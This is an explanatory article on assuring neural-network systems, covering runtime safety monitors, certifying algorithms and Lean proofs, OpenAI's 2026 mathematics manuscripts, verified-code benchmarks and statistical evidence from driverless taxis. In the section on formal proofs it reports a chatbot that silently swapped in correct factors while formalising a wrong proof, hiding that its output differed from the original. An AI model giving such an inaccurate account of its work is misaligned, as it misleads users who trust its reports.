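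The monitor's guarantee does depend on its model of the car's braking. On a wet road that halves the braking force, a car that starts braking 25.8 metres from the wall hits it at about 52 km/h. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would have to take over from the network at about 54 metres, which is much earlier than necessary on a dry road.

Engineers can calculate the boundary of the recoverable states in advance for a car approaching a wall. This is often too hard for an aircraft, so many systems simulate the recovery manoeuvre repeatedly during flight. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that this can remove the need to verify even the fallback in advance. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the fallback only proposes a recovery path, which the monitor then checks. If the fallback fails to propose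 a safe path, the aircraft follows the last path that passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues used the method to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### Flight tests

The best-known runtime assurance system in service supervises human pilots. It is the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

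Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother method on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their system blends the pilot's command with a fallback command, here one for a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable states. The pilot therefore keeps some control until the aircraft reaches that edge and feels no sudden takeover.

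In five flights, the team ran 14 tests with limits on g-force, altitude, horizontal position and combinations of these. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them. The researchers count all 14 tests as successes.

In the g-force test, the system allowed only commands between 0.2 and 4 g. Under the team's simplified equations, this should have kept the aircraft's actual g-force within those limits, but the real aircraft exceeded them by fractions of a g. This did no harm, but such modelling errors are why engineers set limits some way inside the dangerous ones. The tests used a human pilot who was trying to break the limits, which suits a method that makes no assumptions about the primary controller, but they did not include a neural network.

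*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a related Boeing project, in which a network plans a route around another aircraft. The team demonstrated the network in flight on a Cessna Caravan in 2021. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, it succeeded 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable, so a fallback would also have come too late. The researchers conclude that the network needs a safety layer.

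*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes such a layer, which Collins Aerospace built. The network and a backup planner each propose a route, the monitor predicts where both routes lead, and a selector chooses between them. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network. Cofer and two colleagues also used a verifier to analyse the Boeing network and found that the network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

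### Shared causes

Suppose a network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, or one undetected failure in ten million hours. This is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss a danger when the network fails than at any other time.

The monitor is often more likely to fail when the network does, because fog can blind both and a faulty sensor can mislead both. If 1% of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, the monitor misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, or about 1.1% of all failures. The rate of undetected failures is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, 11 times the original figure. The table gives this rate for other percentages and for a much better monitor.

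| Failures with a shared cause | Monitor otherwise misses 1 in 1,000 | Monitor otherwise misses 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Once 1% of failures have a shared cause, making the monitor a thousand times better hardly helps. Civil aviation generally requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. This network fails once in 10,000 hours, so to meet that requirement, fewer than one in 100,000 of its failures could have a shared cause, and the fallback would have to work almost every time. Engineers can hardly measure such a small share directly when failures are this rare, so they have to argue from the design that it is small enough.

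Running several copies of a network has the same weakness. Doran and Veljanovska (2024) note in *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* that such redundancy at least doubles or triples the computation. It protects well against random hardware faults, such as a stray particle flipping a bit. If each of three copies suffers such a fault once in 10,000 hours, two of them will fail in the same hour about three times in 100 million hours, and a majority vote corrects the rest. But if the mistake is in the weights, all three copies make it together, and the vote can't correct it. *GURU* cites nuclear operating experience in which software faults shared by identical copies are the main worry of this kind, and the established defence is to use different designs.

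Different designs can fail together too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were harder. Networks trained on similar data are likely to fail on the same inputs for the same reason.

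A physics-based monitor has no trained weights, so it avoids many of these shared faults. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA drone project in which the assurance software runs independently of the autopilot, so it can keep working if the autopilot crashes. Shared inputs are harder to avoid. In the Boeing and Collins demonstration, the network and the monitor both relied on the position that the other aircraft broadcast by radio, so an error in that position could make both wrong.

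### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that switches sooner can miss fewer dangers, but it also interrupts the network more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000, while the network fails once in 10,000 hours. The monitor then raises a false alarm about every 28 hours, or about 360 false alarms for every real failure.

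Each false alarm interrupts the task, and some interruptions are dangerous, such as a car braking hard on a motorway. If one needless recovery in 100,000 led to an accident, false alarms would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ accidents an hour. That is more than three times the 10⁻⁷ an hour that the monitor would miss if there were no shared causes.

People also stop trusting a system that raises false alarms. During the development of Auto GCAS, a pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before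 the last possible moment. Lift doors can be designed to be much more cautious, because reopening unnecessarily delays passengers by only a few seconds.

Some designs reduce the loss of performance by returning control to the network after a recovery. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes one that also retrains the network during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe choices. The monitor must still check the retrained network, but it should have to intervene less often.

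### Why perception is harder

The monitors described so far are given the positions of the aircraft and the ground, and how fast the aircraft can turn. But a network that interprets camera images must work out where things are. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on its output will treat the road as clear and let the car drive on, because even a correct braking calculation will fail if it uses the wrong distance.

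In TaxiNet, a Boeing system for taxiing aircraft, a simple monitor would need a second source of information to limit what the neural network does. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a network that estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline, and a handwritten controller that steers. The aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the line. A monitor could easily enforce this if it had an accurate satellite position and a map of the runway. Without them, it would have to find the line in the image, which would require something much like the network.

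A trusted check on an image can work when the object has a simple, fixed shape. Doran and Veljanovska accept a network's detection of a stop sign only if a conventional routine confirms that the sign is an octagon. The routine measures the distance from the centre of the shape to its edge all the way round and checks for eight peaks. The check can catch a false detection, but it does not recover a stop sign the network missed. It would also have trouble with a sign half hidden by a branch, and no comparable rule exists for pedestrians.

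Another option is to give the monitor a simpler task. It may only need to detect that something solid is in the way, without identifying it. Ayoosh Bansal and colleagues took this approach in Perception Simplex, which uses a laser scanner and a conventional geometric algorithm to detect obstacles in a car's path. The monitor has its own sensor and no trained network, so it shares fewer causes of failure with the main system. But it cannot predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road, and it may brake for something harmless. Engineers who want it to make such distinctions have to add more of the scene interpretation that required a neural network in the main system.

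Cofer observes that networks are most useful for perception, which is also where they are hardest to verify. In collision avoidance, by contrast, engineers have alternatives and use networks mainly to save memory or computing time. Trusted components therefore offer the strongest guarantees in tasks where engineers could manage without a network.

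## Can the result be checked instead of the system that produced it?

A school must schedule exams so that no student has two at once. Finding such a timetable can take a long search, but checking one is easy. A clerk confirms that no two exams with a student in common are in the same slot. The check is the same whether a person, a neural network or a faulty program produced the timetable. For tasks like this, engineers can check each answer instead of verifying the solver.

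### Certifying algorithms

Some answers are harder to check than a timetable, so the solver has to supply extra evidence. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w (also called a certificate). A separate checker accepts the answer only if w proves that y is correct for x.

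Suppose there are five exams, A to E. Each shares a student with the next, and E shares one with A. A program reports that they can't fit into two slots, morning and afternoon. A bare "no" could come from a bug, so a certifying program also returns the ring A–B–C–D–E–A. If A is in the morning, B must be in the afternoon, C in the morning, D in the afternoon and E in the morning, where it clashes with A. Any set of exams that doesn't fit into two slots contains a ring with an odd number of exams, so a "no" always has a short certificate. The certificate for a "yes" is the timetable.

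The checker still has to be correct. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that an error goes unnoticed only if the solver gives a wrong output and the checker also accepts an invalid certificate. Checkers are usually simple enough to read in full, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* describes how to prove them correct with a proof assistant. The solver can then be as large and opaque as its developers like, because a correct checker will never accept a wrong answer, although the solver may still fail to find an answer.

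### Certificates that no solution exists

With three slots, a "yes" still has a short certificate, but nobody knows of one for every "no". Fitting exams into three slots is NP-complete, so some "no" answers probably have no short certificate, just as some safe networks probably have no short certificate of their safety.

Programs that solve logic puzzles such as 3SAT certify that a puzzle has no solution by writing out their reasoning. For example, "A or B" and "not A or C" together imply "B or C", because A is either true or false. The solver keeps adding such lines until two of them contradict each other, and the checker confirms each line. According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), these certificates allow proof assistants to use outside solvers.

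The list can become enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824, and the colouring that certifies it takes up less than a kilobyte. It is impossible up to 7,825, and their proof takes up about 200 terabytes, roughly 200 billion times as much.

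Neural network verifiers have the same imbalance. A failing input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but the verification competition accepts claims of safety without proof. In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues modified a verifier to also output its proofs of safety, so that a separate program can check them.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof can serve as a certificate if it is detailed enough for a program to check. In the proof assistant Lean, every step of the finished proof names the rule or earlier theorem it uses. A small program called the kernel then checks the steps.

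If Lean's library contains a proof that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers, a new proof that 3 + x = x + 3 can name that theorem and supply 3 for a and x for b. The kernel makes the substitution and compares the result with the claim. If the proof supplied y for b instead, the kernel would get 3 + y = y + 3 and reject the proof.

The kernel that checks the proofs has only a few thousand lines of code, and programmers have written independent checkers that can repeat its work. Nobody has to trust the much larger software that searches for proofs, or a language model that writes them. A model can try thousands of proofs, using the error messages to improve the next attempt, and the failed attempts only waste computing time.

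Lean allows some shortcuts, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) lists. The command "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof. Users can also add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, and a single contradictory axiom makes every statement provable. A third shortcut, native_decide, accepts the output of compiled code, so users must trust the compiler too. Lean can list every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, so readers can look for these shortcuts without studying the proof.

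### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from one of its models, with Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean code never used "sorry". OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

A later release was larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the company warned results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

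Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), from the little-known French site Actu Alt Plus, counts 162 verified manuscripts, or 22% of the total. Both figures can be right, because 42% of 372 families is about 156, and one family can contain several manuscripts.

OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that followed the faulty argument step by step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician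 Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

The more problems a model tries, the more wrong but convincing proofs it is likely to produce. Suppose it tries 4,000 problems, solves 300, and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 3% of the rest. Then 111 of its proofs are wrong, more than a quarter of the apparent successes. Without Lean, experts have to find these by reading. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

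Errors matter more when other people build on the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that 3SAT takes exponential time. Froese and colleagues assumed the hypothesis in their proof that networks with few inputs and few layers can't be verified much faster than piece by piece. If the disproof is correct, their proof no longer establishes that lower bound.

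### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A Lean proof shows that its formal statement is true, but not that the accompanying article is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked for a Lean version, a chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without pointing out the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it could have concluded that the original argument was right.

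They found similar differences in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. One estimate in the written proof controls a function by using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result, and it is proved by a different calculation.

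Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate has to check it separately.

The mismatch is more serious when the formal theorem is weaker than the advertised one. OpenAI also announced in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the Lean code proves only "weak existence". The official statement of the prize problem excludes this as a solution unless the proof also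 establishes further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but it quotes the exclusion directly. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, says that the physicists reviewing the material mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the written claims, which the kernel can't check.

### AI that writes verified programs

People can apply the same method to software. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as an implementation, a specification and a proof. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, programmers write the required conditions next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets them. If the solver can't find a proof, they add intermediate facts as hints. Verus does the same for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. In Lean, programmers usually have to write out more of the proof themselves.

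None of this slows the finished program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that Verus specifications are "ghost code", which the compiler leaves out of the program that runs.

Several benchmarks measure how well language models write such programs. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 tasks in Lean and scores code, specifications and proofs separately. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) uses problems from a contest for human experts and requires all three at once. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and *AlgoVeri* supply the specification and require the code and the proof.

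| Benchmark | What the model receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *VERINA* | A description (for specifications), or code with its specification (for proofs) | Just over 50% for specifications, under 5% for proofs |
| *VerifyThisBench* | A description in ordinary language | Under 4% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | A formal specification | Dafny 82%, Verus 44%, Lean 27% |
| *AlgoVeri* | A formal specification | Dafny 40%, Verus 25%, Lean 8% |

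*AlgoVeri* gives the clearest comparison of the languages because it uses the same 77 classical algorithms, with matching specifications, in all three. Its best results came from Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 31 in Dafny, 19 in Verus and 6 in Lean. Dafny's solver finds many routine steps by itself, so the model has less to write. *A benchmark for vericoding* uses different tasks in each language, so its three rates are less useful for comparing the languages.

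These scores come from models released by the end of 2025, which mostly had limited time for each task. In September 2026, the agents that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used to verify the xv6 kernel completed a far larger proof, though two experts directed the agents.

The best model on *VERINA* wrote a specification that ruled out wrong outputs and allowed all the right ones in only about half its attempts. This is worrying because a program can have a valid proof that it meets a bad specification, so the verifier won't expose the error as it would a failed proof. Suppose a model specifies sorting as "no item in the output is smaller than the one before it" but omits the requirement that the output hold the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier will correctly accept the proof.

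### Using the network only during development

If a network can write a program that engineers can verify, they can use the network only during development, then check the program and install it alone. A reviewer can then trace the program's lines to requirements and correct one part without retraining the network.

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev is an early example. In 2023 Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues reported that it had used a neural network to find shorter machine-code routines for sorting three or five numbers. Engineers then added the routines to a widely used C++ library, which runs without AlphaDev. Such a routine only compares and moves numbers, so its behaviour depends only on their relative order. Five numbers can be in 541 orders, counting ties, so testing one example of each checks the routine for every possible input.

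This approach suits tasks that can be specified exactly and done by a conventional program of manageable size, such as encryption, reading file formats or managing memory. For scheduling or factoring, where a new problem arrives each time, the network can remain in use as long as a checker tests every answer. The same applies to a quantum computer that factors numbers.

For perception, neither option works, because nobody can write the specification and a program that recognised pedestrians would probably need millions of learned details. A network could write those details out as code, but the code would be another network in a different notation, and just as hard to review.

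In open-ended conversation, a checker can test some parts of an answer, such as a calculation or whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited document. It can't test whether medical advice is sound or a summary is fair, because it has no formal definition of either.

Actions that can't be undone are also hard to check because nobody can observe the result beforehand. If a checker rejects a timetable, the solver can easily try again, but a checker for drug doses has to accept or reject each dose before the patient takes it. It can enforce a maximum dose, or prove that a dose is safe according to a model of the body, but the proof is only as reliable as the model. The braking monitor in the previous section had the same weakness on a wet road.

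### Does the burden simply move to the specification?

The main objection to this approach is that people still have to write the specification and make sure it says what they mean. Automatic generation can make a weak specification more dangerous. A programmer asked to sort a list would never return an empty one, even if the specification allowed it. A search program will accept any result that passes, just as Thompson's search used electrical effects no designer had intended.

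Engineers can test specifications too, by deliberately breaking the program, for example by making it drop the last item of a list, and seeing whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification is too weak. They can also check that the cases they care about meet the theorem's assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's empty theorem about power failures would have failed this check, because it assumed a fresh disk and so did not cover a disk with files on it.

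A second person or model can also write an independent specification and try to prove that the two are equivalent. CLEVER, another benchmark from 2025, requires models to prove their specifications equivalent to hidden ones written by people. Comparing specifications this way catches many mistakes, but both specifications can reflect the same misunderstanding, just as the 27 separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared faults.

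Defenders of formal proof also point out that engineers who test a program without proving anything still have to know what it should do, and have to worry about whether the code does it. A proof saves them more work when the specification is short compared with the program. Two short conditions are enough to specify any sorting routine, however complicated. But the abstract specification of the seL4 kernel ran to about 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code, and people had to judge whether those lines described the kernel they wanted.

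## Can testing and operating experience stand in for proof?

We can count a self-driving car's crashes even though nobody can write the specification needed to prove that it recognizes pedestrians correctly. If a system has run for long enough without a serious failure, people may reasonably trust it without knowing how it works, as passengers trust a taxi driver. The time required depends on how rare serious failures have to be.

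### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. For example, 300 flawless trials show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 1% of the time.

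Testing a system against civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still take about 340 years.

Two papers made this argument about conventional software in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure with one computer, and 114 years with 10,000 computers. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini argued that if all you know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the odds are even that it will run for another t hours without failing.

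The calculation doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so it is the same for a network as for a program. But it assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, fixing a bug creates a new system, so the count of trials starts again.

Extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as engineers fix it may not avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The remaining bugs are hard to find because they rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000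 years of operation.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more operation, but the result depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that judges each output is correct. They also rejected the fixed limit that some readers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford.

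### The record of driverless taxis

Human drivers kill people far more often than once in a billion hours, so a driverless car has an easier standard to meet. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety, using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To measure its death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

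Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The table combines figures from Clubic and Waymo's own safety page. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the other two.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
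|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag opened | 82% | 357 | 78 | 435 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 185 | 1,026 |
| Injury at an intersection | 96% | 390 | 16 | 406 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 | 6 | 92 |

Waymo did this analysis itself, counting every crash regardless of fault. It estimated the human figures from police reports and distances driven in the same areas, and applied a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be over 70%.

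The serious-injury figure is based on only about three crashes. A fleet that has three crashes over this distance could have a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 per same distance, so the true reduction probably lies between 85% and 99%. That range ignores uncertainty in the human benchmark, but the benchmark would have to be several times too high to erase the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published an independent study in July 2026. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the institute's researchers reviewed 736 crashes that several companies had reported between 2021 and 2024, and estimated that a human driver would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of the crashes in that 22% while driving about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. TechSpot's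 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Chance cannot explain this gap, since 64 crashes are consistent with a long-run rate of about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. It could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo supplied its mileage.

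The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver in these cities. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard.

### Deaths, new cities and new software

The same record gives little evidence about deaths. Clubic notes that Waymo's cars have not driven far enough for fatal crashes to be analysed separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a Tucson news report, describes one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

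Nothing in that account suggests the Waymo car was at fault, but the human death rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. One death in n miles raises the 95% upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Over 271 million miles, that is 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, higher than the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than that, and the fall in serious injuries suggests that they are. However, using injuries to predict deaths assumes that the ratio of the worst mistakes to lesser ones is about the same for a network as for a person.

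Results also vary from city to city. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figures cover five of the 15 cities where it operates. In Atlanta, it had driven only 8.6 million miles by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, if Atlanta resembles the five cities as a whole. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-six chance of having no serious crashes, so even a record of none in Atlanta would prove little.

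The same problem arises when the cars drive on different kinds of road. The comparison covers city streets, and in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites.

Strictly speaking, each software update restarts the count. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. If it replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have between three and four serious crashes over that distance, so a version with none would have barely enough miles to show that it was safer than they are, and by then its successor would be on the road. Showing the same for deaths would take 16 months of driving at that rate without one.

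In practice, successive versions have much in common, and the results have been steady. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes after 56.7 million miles and now reports 93%. The later figure includes the earlier miles, so the two are not independent, but updates have evidently not made the cars much worse on average.

Averages can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The cars had not hit any children, so the fault could not have shown up in injury statistics.

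### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the conclusion can be little more than the belief the engineers started with. Engineers who can test a program for only a thousand hours can't conclude that it will probably run for a million without failure unless they almost believed that before testing it.

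A developer's past successes can justify such a belief, but only a weak one. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which a developer who has succeeded in all n past projects has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. Even after ten successes in ten projects, the next product has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that experts can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies an expert who states a system's failure probability and his confidence in that claim. Suppose he is 99% sure that the system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, if he is wrong, it fails on every demand. The overall chance of failure on a demand could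 then be just over 1%, about a thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's doubt.

Test results can reduce that doubt. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system has no fault that could kill anyone, and want to show that its rate of fatal failures is at most r. The worst assumption is that the other 10% of their belief sits just above r, where testing has the most trouble ruling it out. After n hours without a failure, their confidence is

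0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻ʳⁿ).

If assessors are already 90% confident that a system has no faults, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below r after about 0.75/r hours of testing without a failure. This is a quarter of the testing that the 3/n rule requires, but for the aviation target of one failure per billion hours it is still 750 million hours. The assessors must also justify the initial 90%. A proof might do so for a small program, but engineers know that a network for recognising pedestrians makes mistakes. Prior evidence therefore helps most with systems that are already easier to verify.

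Dividing the task into scenarios can save much more testing. Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car once in 10 million miles. If a simulated car meets 30,000 such children without hitting one, it hits fewer than one in 10,000, so this scenario adds fewer than one collision per 100 billion miles. Showing that on the road would take 300 billion miles of driving. Engineers can do the same for cyclists, red lights and every other danger they can list, then add up the results.

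This assumes that they know how often each scenario occurs and that the simulated camera images and pedestrians are realistic enough. It also assumes that the list of scenarios is complete, and the 3/n rule limits how well driving can confirm that. If 10 million miles of driving have revealed no danger missing from the list, such dangers could still occur up to three times in 10 million miles. At that rate, if one in ten were fatal, they alone would cause three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

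### A statistical certificate for a braking system

Regulators could turn this kind of evidence into a formal test. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that the European Union's AI Act and similar rules require risk to be acceptable without quantifying what is acceptable. They propose that a public authority first set a maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer must then show by sampling that the system's failure probability stays below δ, which doesn't require anyone to have access to the network's weights.

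The sampling tool RoMA takes an input that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly altered copies, and records the highest score among the wrong answers for each copy. If those scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. On small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

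In Levy and Perl's worked example, an emergency braking system must fail to recognise pedestrians less than once in a billion hours. They divide this allowance among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They don't apply the method to an actual network, so the example has no measured failure rate, and they don't say how many images the test would need.

Under Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about ln(100)/(2δ²) samples to show with 99% confidence that a network's true error rate is at most δ above its measured rate. For δ = 10⁻⁹, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. Simply counting failures would take 4.6 billion images without an error to show, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below 10⁻⁹.

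Relying on the bell curve is another problem, because a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean, while a thousand samples seldom reach beyond three or four. A good fit in the middle of the curve is therefore weak evidence about its far end. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The procedure also starts only from images that the network already gets right, so it does not count pedestrians the network misses in unaltered pictures.

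The method is more convincing for targets such as one failure in a thousand. Its first stage is useful for any target, because it requires an authority to state publicly how much risk it accepts.

### From a safety target to an error rate

Test engineers also need to know what error rate to require of the network itself. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives this rate for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. Pilots watch for the signs too, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, and the network may miss no more than two signs in 10,000.

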